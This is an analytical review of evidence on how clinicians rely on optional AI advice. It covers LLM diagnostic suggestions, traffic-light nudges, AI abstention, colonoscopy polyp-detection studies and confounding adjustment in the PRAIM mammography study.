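Choosing when to consult AI is supposed to protect against wrong advice because clinicians will consult it when they are unsure and will check what it advises. But advice is harder to check when they are unsure. A physician with a firm opinion can compare the advice with it, whereas one who has no idea what is wrong with the patient can only look the suggestion up elsewhere or judge whether it sounds right.

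A study from Seoul National University Hospital suggests that sounding right is a poor test. As AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports, Jiyoung Song and colleagues had ten readers evaluate 100 chest cases on X-ray, CT, MRI or PET, with diagnostic suggestions from a language model. In one arrangement, GPT-5 received the patient's details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and was right in 76% of cases. In the other, the older GPT-4o received the same details with the images themselves, and was right in 27%. (AuntMinnie credits the written descriptions with the whole improvement, but the model changed as well.)

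Each suggestion came with a rationale, which the study scored for quality. Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71).

Suppose readers normally reject 30% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones. Given these ratios, with a better rationale they would reject about 25% of correct suggestions and accept about 42% of wrong ones. For every 100 suggestions from the model that was right 76% of the time, readers would accept about 4 more correct suggestions and 3 more wrong ones. With the model that was right 27% of the time, they would accept about 1 more correct suggestion and 9 more wrong ones.

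Two of the study's cases show how similar good and bad advice can look. One patient had a mass in her chest wall, and the model wrongly suggested a synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. Another patient had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. Three of five readers misdiagnosed it at first, but all five got it right after seeing the model's correct suggestion, whose rationale scored 5 out of 5.

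Expertise protected readers best, roughly halving the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). Confidence in their own reading helped less (odds ratio 0.80). This suggests that consulting only when unsure may not be safe, because readers would see the advice when they are most likely to accept a wrong suggestion. However, the effect of confidence was modest, and the study did not test optional consultation.

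Knowing that advice comes from a machine doesn't seem to make physicians more wary of it. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty in which physicians rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from a human specialist. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. That may be reasonable if the advice is good, but there is no sign that physicians checked the AI's advice more carefully.

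Doctors seeing real patients may be harder to sway. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot used when patients move from primary care to a specialist. The researchers reasoned that if doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes should differ from those of doctors without it. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly.

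They call this compelling evidence against direct copying, which seems too strong. The notes would also look alike if doctors ignored the chatbot or if its answers usually matched theirs. Comparing whole sets of notes could also easily miss a few wrong diagnoses that doctors had taken from the chatbot.

### A traffic light beside the advice

If clinicians can't easily judge advice from its wording, software could tell them how much to trust it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors.

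The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). Both groups could decline the advice, so being able to decline it did not prevent some errors that a better warning could.

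The 7.6-point average covers both vignettes with correct advice and vignettes with wrong advice, and the cues may have had very different effects on the two. The table shows three invented splits that would each produce the published average. The last column applies each split to a tool that is wrong 5% of the time instead of 50%.

| What the cues might have done | Change when advice is correct | Change when advice is wrong | Average in the trial | Average if 5% of advice is wrong |
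|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped physicians spot wrong advice | 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| Made physicians distrust all advice | −5.0 | +20.2 | +7.6 | −3.7 |
| Made physicians reason better throughout | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |

A hospital would want to know which row is closest to the truth before buying such a system, because a cue that makes physicians distrust every recommendation would do harm if the tool were usually right. Separate scores for the three sound and three flawed recommendations would answer much of that question.

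The intervention was also more than a nudge. A physician who saw a red light got a second opinion from three more language models, so some of the improvement may have come from better information rather than more careful thought.

The planted errors may have made those models look unusually good at flagging bad advice. A human inserted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar material may well make it too and approve the bad recommendation. A trial using ChatGPT's natural errors would be a harder test.

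### When the software decides to stay silent

A traffic light leaves doubtful advice on the screen, where it can still mislead the clinician, but selective prediction withholds it. The software estimates how reliable each of its predictions is and shows only those that score above a threshold. The clinician decides the remaining cases without a prediction.

This moves the choice to the software. Unlike a clinician deciding whether to open an on-demand display, the software already has the output and can use signs that the output is unreliable, such as a score near the middle of the range or a poor record with similar patients.

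Developers have often used simulations to estimate the benefit of letting the software abstain. They take past decisions that clinicians made without AI and assume that clinicians would decide the same way whenever the software abstains. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption.

The study's 259 clinicians worked in hospitals in nine US states. They assessed patients with acute respiratory failure, a common breathing emergency that is often misdiagnosed. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these, or none. The clinicians judged how likely each condition was and chose among antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

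An AI model had made 135 predictions, one for each condition in each of 45 patients. The researchers picked out 28 predictions with an average accuracy of 10%. The other 107 averaged 91%.

Each clinician first assessed three patients without AI, then six with it. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the 28 bad ones. The second group also had to pass a quiz question confirming that the message did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

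The table covers only the conditions for which the model was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis correct | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Absent condition diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present condition missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment decision correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given without need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |

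(The paper's appendix gives slightly lower figures for correct diagnoses, 63%, 53% and 62%, with the same pattern.)

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented most of the loss in diagnostic accuracy and nearly all the extra false alarms and unnecessary treatments. But it did not reduce the number of needed treatments that clinicians withheld. Of every 100 needed treatments, they withheld 31 without AI, 41 when they saw the wrong predictions, and 42 when the software abstained instead. The increase from 31 to 42 was statistically significant, but the increase in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not.

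Wrong predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 21 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training than physicians, and by 6 points among physicians. The researchers did not test this difference for significance because the groups were too small.

### How silence becomes a signal

Clinicians may have taken the abstention to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Anyone used to detection software, where an unmarked image is reassuring, would naturally read it that way. A message that the software made no prediction looks much like a message that it found nothing, and one quiz question may not be enough to prevent the confusion.

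The diagnoses fit this explanation. When the software abstained, clinicians diagnosed fewer conditions that were absent and missed more that were present, as they would if they had become less willing to diagnose or treat in general. The treatment decisions fit less well, because clinicians withheld more needed treatments but gave unnecessary ones about as often as they had without AI.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The software still showed its predictions for other conditions, and those conditions may have come to mind more easily than the one it left out. If the screen shows that heart failure is likely but gives no prediction for pneumonia, a clinician may settle on heart failure and stop there. This problem couldn't arise in an earlier experiment, in which people looked for animals in wildlife photographs, because the AI gave either its whole answer or none.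 In that experiment, abstaining did reduce the harm from inaccurate AI.

The researchers also think that an abstention may make a case seem harder and lead clinicians to think more slowly and analytically, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate the cases as harder, but only by a tenth of a point on a four-point scale (1.27 against 1.17 without AI). Such a small change seems unlikely to explain 11 more withheld treatments per 100.

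An abstention can also be informative, and clinicians may read it in the wrong direction. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 300 have pneumonia. The software classifies 200 patients as having pneumonia, of whom 180 do, and 600 as not having it, of whom 30 do. It abstains on the remaining 200, of whom 90 have pneumonia. These patients have a 45% chance of pneumonia, compared with 30% for patients overall, so a clinician who takes the abstention as a "no" lowers the estimate when it should go up.

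With other software, a patient might be less likely to have the condition when the software abstains, or just as likely as before. Clinicians can't tell which from the message alone. A hospital could calculate how common each condition is among the patients on whom its software abstains and tell clinicians, although a number on the screen would itself be a kind of prediction.

The comparison with no AI is complicated because all the clinicians assessed the patients without AI first, so tiredness or haste could have contributed to their withholding needed treatments later. That would explain why they withheld them at about the same rate whether the software showed a wrong prediction or abstained. But clinicians withheld slightly fewer needed treatments in the later cases when the AI's predictions were accurate, so the effect of tiredness can't have been overwhelming. The comparison between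 the two AI groups doesn't have this problem. In that comparison, clinicians gave fewer unnecessary treatments with abstention but withheld no fewer needed ones.

The experiment was also close to a best case for selective prediction, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose which predictions to hide. Real software has to estimate its own reliability, so it would show some wrong predictions and hide many more correct ones. Hiding correct predictions is a loss, because seeing them raised the accuracy of treatment decisions from 76% to between 81% and 83%.

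Even so, abstention gave the highest overall treatment accuracy in this experiment. Weighted by the number of good and bad predictions, accuracy was roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the bad ones hidden. These figures count an untreated patient and an unnecessary drug as equally bad.

A clinician who chooses not to open an AI recommendation learns nothing about it, so that choice can't mislead them the way the software's abstention can. If the traffic light were outside the closed recommendation, clinicians could weigh the software's reliability as well as their own doubts when deciding whether to look. But a red light without advice would cause the same problem as an abstention, because some clinicians would take it as a warning about the patient rather than the software.

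## How clinicians use optional AI in routine care

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which clinicians used an AI for a few hours and their decisions did not affect patients. Among procedures, colonoscopy provides the best evidence of what happens when optional AI becomes part of routine care, because many hospitals have installed polyp-detection software and often already record each doctor's polyp detection rate.

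During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back. AI software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and sometimes also plays a sound. The endoscopist decides whether the spot is a polyp and whether to remove it, and can often turn the software off. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so a polyp behind a fold stays hidden unless the endoscopist flattens the fold.

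### Adenoma detection rate

Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it. According to *Computer-Aided Detection in Colonoscopy* (Ahmed, Le Breton and Berzin, 2026), recent guidelines raised the target ADR from 25% to 35%.

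Nobody knows how many adenomas a patient really has, so researchers can't calculate sensitivity as they would in a reader study. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is a practical substitute, but it counts a patient with five adenomas the same as a patient with one, so many studies also report adenomas per colonoscopy. ADR also ignores adenoma size and false alarms, and it depends on the patients, since older people and men have more adenomas.

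Early trials of the software showed large gains in ADR. In one with 685 patients, which Sánchez describes, ADR was 40.4% without AI and 54.8% with it. Later trials lowered the average gain. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients and estimates that GI Genius, a widely used system, multiplies ADR by 1.15 (95% credible interval 1.08 to 1.22), which would raise an endoscopist's ADR from 40% to 46%.

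### MD Anderson: on in half of procedures

In *Performance and attitudes toward real-time computer-aided polyp detection during colonoscopy*, Nehme, Coronel and colleagues (2023) studied the use of a polyp detection system at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. Each endoscopist could decide when to activate the system, and they did so in 52.1% of procedures. They found 1.08 adenomas per colonoscopy after the system became available and 1.04 before, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.65). The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which at least one adenoma is found, did not change significantly either.

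The result was much the same for screening and follow-up colonoscopies with the software on, at 1.27 adenomas compared with 1.17 before (p = 0.45). Even this small difference may flatter the software. As Rex, in *Another Real-World U.S. Trial of Computer-Aided Detection Fails To Impress*, points out, endoscopists with high detection rates turned it on more often than those with low rates. The procedures with AI therefore included more work by people who find more adenomas anyway. (The German mammography programme, where radiologists choose a viewer for each examination, raises the same difficulty.)

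In a survey of MD Anderson's endoscopists and staff, 82% complained of too many false alarms, 59% of distraction and 47% of longer procedures, although the recorded median procedure time had not changed significantly. Before the software arrived, 62.5% of the endoscopists expected it to raise the adenoma detection rate, but after using it only 23.5% believed that it would.

### Why endoscopists switch the software off

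False alarms are also the main complaint in *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 13 Canadian endoscopists. Some earlier studies found 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them brief flashes over bubbles, debris or normal folds. Each one is easy to dismiss, but the endoscopist still has to look at it. Some interviewees said the interruptions had led them to turn the software off.

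The interviews suggest the decision to use AI depends on career stage. Early-career endoscopists liked having "extra eyes" and often responded to every box the software drew. Mid-career endoscopists searched for themselves and used the software as a safety net, having learned which boxes to ignore. Most late-career endoscopists had stopped using it, saying it rarely showed them anything important they had missed, though several tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved.

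The study included only 13 people, and two of them didn't fit the pattern, so the link to career stage is only a hypothesis. It also seems to conflict with the MD Anderson finding that clinicians with higher detection rates used the software more. The two findings could both be true if clinicians with long experience don't always have high detection rates, but neither study can show that.

### Stanford: almost always on, and still no gain

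Low use is an obvious explanation for MD Anderson's result, but it can't explain Stanford's. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) describes how GI Genius was installed in one outpatient unit there for three months in 2022. Small signs on the monitors reminded people to consider turning it on, but endoscopists could leave it off. They used it in 1,008 of 1,037 eligible colonoscopies (97.2%).

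The main analysis compared 619 screening and follow-up colonoscopies that 24 endoscopists performed with the software to 619 that they had performed shortly before. The adenoma detection rate was 41.8% before and 40.1% with the software. Ladabaum and colleagues also tracked five Stanford units without the software to subtract any change unrelated to AI. After this correction and adjustment for differences between patients, the odds ratio for finding an adenoma was 1.14 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.56). Endoscopists with low starting rates did not clearly benefit more than the others.

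The Stanford study's confidence interval is too wide to prove that the software doesn't work in practice, though people often cite the study as proof. The interval comfortably includes an odds ratio of about 1.3, which corresponds to the average benefit in the pooled trials at Stanford's starting rate. The interval's width implies that ADR would have had to rise by nearly 8 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. The study does count against a benefit as large as the 14 points in the early trial of 685 patients.

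*Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* (Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues, 2024) reports two surveys of the same 24 endoscopists, one before they learned the trial's result and one after. Twenty-two answered the first and 21 the second. After trying the software, about 80% trusted it to detect polyps visible on the screen, and 72% wanted it for all their colonoscopies. The trial's result surprised 62% of them.

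The endoscopists' impressions of their own performance were unreliable. In the first survey, 43% thought the software had improved their performance, but only 10% thought it had found a meaningful number of polyps they had missed. When asked to explain the result, 62% agreed that the software might not have found many extra polyps. A third thought endoscopists might have ignored the boxes because there were so many. Another explanation, chosen by 29%, was that endoscopists might have relaxed their efforts to expose the whole lining, although 48% had earlier said the software made them concentrate on exposing it better.

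More than half of the endoscopists had muted the polyp-detection software's sound. Watkins and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the software's green box is hard to miss. Eleven follow-up interviews produced no single explanation either, although some endoscopists mentioned a friendly competition to spot the polyp before the software did.

### The Veterans Affairs study

In June 2026, Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues published *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, which compared 42 US Veterans Affairs facilities that received GI Genius devices with 97 that did not. The study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies by 816 endoscopists, enough to detect a modest benefit.

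| | Before | After | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 facilities with devices | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 points (3.48 to 4.74) |
| 97 control facilities | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 points (−1.16 to −0.28) |

The two changes differed by 4.9 percentage points, or about one more patient in every 20 with an adenoma found. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.28). *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, from GI & Hepatology News, reports this as a 22% higher likelihood of finding an adenoma, but 22% is the increase in the odds. Because adenomas were found so often, the likelihood rose less, by about 10% relative to the control facilities.

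This is the effect of having the devices in the building, because the researchers had no record of which procedures used them. In a survey of 124 endoscopists, about three-quarters said they used the software in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies. If it was on in 80% of all procedures, and detection stayed the same in the rest, the likelihood of finding an adenoma rose by about 12% when it was on. That is close to the 15% in the pooled trials, although endoscopists who answered the survey may use the software more often than those who didn't.

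It is not entirely clear how the facilities got their devices. The journal abstract describes the 42 facilities as randomly selected, but a summary from the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) describes a rollout that favoured those with low detection rates. Facilities chosen after a period of low detection tend to improve even without a new device. The study's MedPath register entry excludes facilities that acquired devices through non-random assignment, which may reconcile the two accounts. Either way, the 42 facilities started only 1.1 points below the controls and finished 3.8 points above them, so catching up to the controls could explain only a small part of the gain.

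It is less clear whether the extra adenomas matter to patients. Detection of other lesions did not improve, and the researchers had no data on polyp size. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026), also from GI & Hepatology News, describes a separate analysis of US health records in which interval cancers occurred at nearly half the rate with AI-assisted colonoscopy. But that analysis compared AI with earlier practice, and other things may have changed in the meantime.

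### Why practice looked worse than the trials

Turning the software on in half of procedures roughly halves its benefit, so low use probably helps explain why MD Anderson saw little or no gain in adenoma detection rate. It can't explain the same finding at Stanford, where the software was almost always on, or in several randomised trials.

False alarms better explain why clinicians turn the software off than why it lacks benefit when it is on. Half of the Veterans Affairs respondents thought there were too many false alarms, yet detection at their facilities rose. The endoscopists there did not take noticeably more samples of harmless tissue, so they seem to have dismissed most of the false alarms. They might also have dismissed some correct alerts, as Ladabaum and colleagues suspect their own endoscopists did, but nobody has counted how often this happens in routine care.

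A more worrying possibility is that endoscopists become complacent. In MDedge's *Who Is Helped by AI Use During Colonoscopy?*, Dr. Sharma, one of the researchers behind the early trials, describes complacent endoscopists and the opposite type, who constantly try to overrule the device. Complacency would be particularly harmful if endoscopists exposed the lining less carefully, because the software can't mark what never appears on screen. There is little evidence that this happens. Procedure times didn't change at Stanford, and the time spent withdrawing the camera didn't change in the Veterans Affairs data. But time is a crude measure of care, and neither study scored how well endoscopists exposed the lining.

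Lack of blinding could have inflated the early results. An endoscopist in a trial knows whether the software is on and usually knows what the researchers hope to find. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) depends on effort, so someone who searches harder in the AI group will find more adenomas even if the software's boxes don't help. Watkins and colleagues add that the endoscopists were often experienced and had co-written the trials. This may partly explain why the early results were so strong, but it doesn't fit the Veterans Affairs result as well, because those endoscopists were doing their normal work.

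Expertise is the hardest explanation to assess. Experts may have little left to gain from AI, and some randomised trials support this. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ten examiners with over ten years' experience had an adenoma detection rate of 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without it. In a larger trial, reported in the conference collection *Late-breaking trials in IBD*, the rates were 54.7% with AI and 53.9% without it. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that AI was no worse than standard colonoscopy in Taiwan, but the only significant gains were in an exploratory subgroup and came from very small adenomas.

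However, the early trial with the 14-point gain used experienced endoscopists, and a Chinese trial that MDedge describes found a larger gain among experts (32.8% to 42.3%) than among non-experts (32.1% to 37.5%). The Veterans Affairs study, much larger than any of these, found similar gains at every starting level. Even endoscopists who started above 65% improved, although Dominitz had expected weaker ones to benefit more.

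Sample size explains much of the disagreement. The odds ratio in the conference trial was 1.04, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.30, which includes the Veterans Affairs estimate of 1.22. Studies of a few hundred or a thousand patients would often miss a real benefit of about 5 points. Most likely, the first trials overstated a modest benefit, and the later studies in routine care were too small to detect it. Some hospitals may still gain less than others because of how their endoscopists use the software.

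### How reliance shifts over the years

A few months of data can't show whether clinicians come to rely on AI more as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed one US hospital system for five years after it began using software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the software detects a clot, it shows an orange alert and a preview of the suspicious image. Radiologists don't have to examine the preview and can reject the finding.

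In the first year, radiologists rejected the AI's finding in about 30% of the scans it flagged. By the second year the rate had fallen to 12% (around 13% according to the paper's results section), and it then levelled off. When the AI found no clot, radiologists diagnosed one anyway in 2% to 3% of scans throughout.

The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists learned from their patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or that they checked the flags less carefully. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know which flags were correct. Learning should mainly reduce rejections of correct flags, while less careful checking would also reduce rejections of wrong ones. Follow-up scans don't answer the question, because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days and treatment could have dissolved a clot by then.

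The group of radiologists may also have changed. Each was active in the data for under two years on average, new sites joined until 2022, and the software's interface improved over time. Part of the fall could therefore come from sceptics leaving, or from newcomers who had never worked without the AI.

The 5% of radiologists who rejected flags most often behaved differently from the rest. Their rejection rate started at about 65% or more, fell to about 30% by the second year and rose to about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that these radiologists may have deferred too much at first and then recovered their independence. But the top 5% can be different people each year, and a radiologist who sees only a few flags can easily reject half of them by chance.

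Radiologists who seldom examined the preview, holding the cursor over it for about 8% of alerts, agreed with 81% of flags. Those who examined it most, at about 45% of alerts, also agreed with 81%, while those in between agreed with 91%. Ignoring the AI and checking it closely can evidently lead to the same rejection rate.

### What happens when the AI is off again

If AI changes how clinicians work, the change may persist when they turn it off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the months before and after the software arrived. Sánchez reports a total of 19 endoscopists and 1,443 colonoscopies.

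HMP Global Learning Network reports that the adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspected over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

The main objection is that the study had no comparison centres without AI, so other changes that winter, such as a different mix of patients, could have contributed. In the study's analysis, patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, so a modest shift in who came for a colonoscopy could change the detection rate. The researchers accounted for age and sex, but patients could have differed in other ways. However, Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, describes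 random assignment of colonoscopies after the software arrived. If so, endoscopists weren't simply leaving the AI off for patients who seemed unlikely to have polyps.

"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. Experienced endoscopists seem unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within a few months. They could more easily get used to waiting for the AI's green box and search less actively when the AI is off. That habit might fade quickly once they knew about it. The evidence is also mixed. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal, and Dominitz and colleagues regard the question as open.

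If the Polish effect is real, giving endoscopists optional AI could lower their overall detection rate if they often leave it off. Suppose their ADR is 28.4% before they get the software. With it on, their ADR rises by a relative 15%, to 32.7%, and with it off, it drops to the Polish figure of 22.4%. They would need to use the software in almost 60% of procedures just to find as many adenomas as before. If they used it in 52%, as at MD Anderson, their overall ADR would be just under 28%, slightly lower than before they had the software. Comparing their procedures with and without AI would still show a benefit of about 10 percentage points.

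## Why comparing cases read with and without AI misleads when readers choose

When clinicians choose which cases to read with AI, those cases, or the clinicians who read them, often differ from the rest. Researchers call this self-selection. A confounder is anything that influences both the decision to use the AI and the result, such as the endoscopist's skill in the MD Anderson study.

Self-selection is unusually well documented in PRAIM, a German mammography study that Nora Eisemann, Stefan Bunk and colleagues reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The analysis covers 461,818 women whose mammograms were read by 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

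In German screening, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In PRAIM, each radiologist chose for every examination whether to use their usual viewing software or a viewer with AI from the company Vara. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one radiologist submitted their report from the AI viewer. The AI group had 260,739 examinations and the control group had 201,079. In 59% of the AI group, only one radiologist had used the AI viewer.

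The AI viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist called one of these unsuspicious, an alert highlighted the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

### How the worklist influenced the choice of viewer

Because radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the list of waiting examinations, some went through all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest.

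They had practical reasons for this. Untagged examinations were more likely to go to a consensus conference, and marks a radiologist drew in one viewer did not display properly in another. It was easier to use the same software as colleagues who worked without AI. For part of the study, the AI viewer also lacked a way to enlarge all four images at once, which helps when examining a suspicious spot.

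As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had the "normal" tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. This small difference matters because 2,836 of the 2,881 cancers were in untagged examinations. These made up 40.6% of the AI group and 46.7% of the control group, so if the AI had made no difference, the cancer detection rate would still have been about 13% lower in the AI group.

The table separates the two kinds of examination. The rates for tagged and untagged examinations are calculated from the paper's counts.

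| Cancers found per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 0.13 | 0.23 | −45% |
| Not tagged | 15.7 | 12.5 | +25% |
| All examinations | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |

Among untagged examinations, which included nearly all the cancers, the AI group's detection rate was 25% higher. Over all examinations it was only 8% higher, because a larger share of the women in the AI group almost certainly didn't have cancer.

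### Propensity scores and overlap weighting

When there is one confounder with two values, researchers can compare cases read with and without AI separately for each value, as the table does. PRAIM also had to account for differences among radiologists in skill and in how often they used the AI viewer. The 119 radiologists worked in 547 combinations, or reader sets. An average set read 844 examinations and found about five cancers, far too few for a separate comparison within each set.

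A propensity score avoids this problem by summarising the confounders in one number, the probability that an examination with given characteristics is read with AI. Weighting the examinations by this score can make the two groups comparable.

A hypothetical clinic has 20,000 examinations, half of them tagged normal. For simplicity, the tagged examinations contain no cancers. In the other 10,000, radiologists find 10 cancers per 1,000 without AI and 12 per 1,000 with it, so the AI's true effect is a 20% increase in the detection rate.

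| | Tagged normal | Not tagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read with AI | 8,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Cancers found with AI | 0 | 48 | 48 (4.0 per 1,000) |
| Read without AI | 2,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Cancers found without AI | 0 | 60 | 60 (7.5 per 1,000) |

The plain comparison suggests that using the AI almost halves cancer detection, when in fact it increases it.

The first step is to calculate the propensity scores. Radiologists used the AI for 8,000 of the 10,000 tagged examinations, so every tagged examination has a score of 0.8. Every untagged examination has a score of 0.4.

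The second step is to weight each examination by the probability of the choice that the radiologist did not make. If *e* is the propensity score, then

$$\text{weight} = \begin{cases} 1 - e & \text{if read with AI} \\ e & \text{if read without AI} \end{cases}$$

A tagged examination gets a weight of 0.2 if it was read with AI, because most tagged examinations were, and 0.8 if it was read without AI. An untagged examination gets 0.6 if it was read with AI and 0.4 if it was not.

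The last step is to count again with these weights.

| Weighted counts | Tagged normal | Not tagged | Cancers | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read with AI | 1,600 | 2,400 | 28.8 | 7.2 |
| Read without AI | 1,600 | 2,400 | 24 | 6.0 |

Both groups now have the same mix of tagged and untagged examinations, and the comparison gives the correct answer of 20% more cancers.

This method is called overlap weighting because it gives the most weight to examinations that the radiologist was about equally likely to read with or without AI. If a radiologist uses AI for every examination, the propensity score is 1 and the weight is 0, because there are no examinations read without AI to compare them with. An older method, inverse propensity weighting, weights each examination by 1 divided by the probability of the choice the radiologist made. An examination read with AI when the probability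 of using it was 1 in 100 then counts as 100 examinations, and a few such examinations can dominate the result.

### What the adjustment did in PRAIM

Eisemann and colleagues had not expected radiologists to sort examinations by tag. They learned of it from feedback sessions during data collection and had to change their analysis plan. To choose a new method, they tested several on simulated data with this bias, and only overlap weighting followed by a simple regression gave unbiased results with enough statistical power. When researchers change the plan during a study, they may settle on whichever method gives the most attractive result. Choosing by simulation reduces that risk, and Eisemann and colleagues have also published their data and code.

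The researchers calculated propensity scores from the AI's tag and the reader set. After weighting, the detection rate was 17.6% higher in the AI group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), at 6.7 versus 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women. The next table shows how much each confounder mattered. Its middle row is a rough calculation from the published counts.

| AI group compared with control group | Cancers found | Women recalled |
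|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +8% | +16% |
| Adjusted for the tag only | +23% | +28% |
| Adjusted for the tag and the reader set | +17.6% | −2.5% |

The tag made the AI group look worse at finding cancer than it was, while the other confounder, differences between reader sets, made it look better.

Without adjustment, radiologists recalled many more women in the AI group. Adjusting for the tag widens the gap, but adjusting for reader set, meaning which radiologists read the mammograms, removes it. Presumably the radiologists who used the AI viewer most already recalled more women than others, or worked at sites that did. PRAIM's finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends almost entirely on the adjustment for reader set.

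Because of the weighting, the 17.6% also describes only radiologists who switched between viewers. The published counts imply that 62 reader sets appeared only in the AI group and 160 only in the control group, so these 222 sets contribute practically nothing to the estimate. If constant use of the AI made some radiologists recall more women, the estimate would hardly reflect it. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if every radiologist had to use the AI.

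### What the adjustment cannot rule out

Eisemann and colleagues got similar results when they changed the statistical model. Adjusting for each radiologist separately gave an increase of 19.0%, and adding the women's age, breast density and screening history left it at 17.6%. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on details of the model, but they can't detect a confounder that every version leaves out.

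The researchers also ran a placebo analysis, which replaced the AI with an intervention that had no effect but kept the biased reading behaviour. A sound method should find no difference in this test, and theirs found a difference of 0.8%. They take this to indicate "no residual confounding", but that claim is too strong. The 95% confidence interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test can't exclude a bias more than half the size of the main result. The placebo analysis also keeps the model's assumptions, so it can confirm that the weighting removes the bias the researchers know about, but it can't detect bias from a reason for choosing the AI that the model leaves out.

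This kind of bias could arise if radiologists switched viewers while reading a mammogram, because the viewer in which they submitted the report determined the group. For example, a radiologist might open an untagged mammogram in the AI viewer, see an obvious tumour and move to the usual software to mark it for the conference. The cancer would then count towards the control group. Weighting by the tag can't correct this, because untagged mammograms get the same propensity score whether or not they show an obvious tumour.

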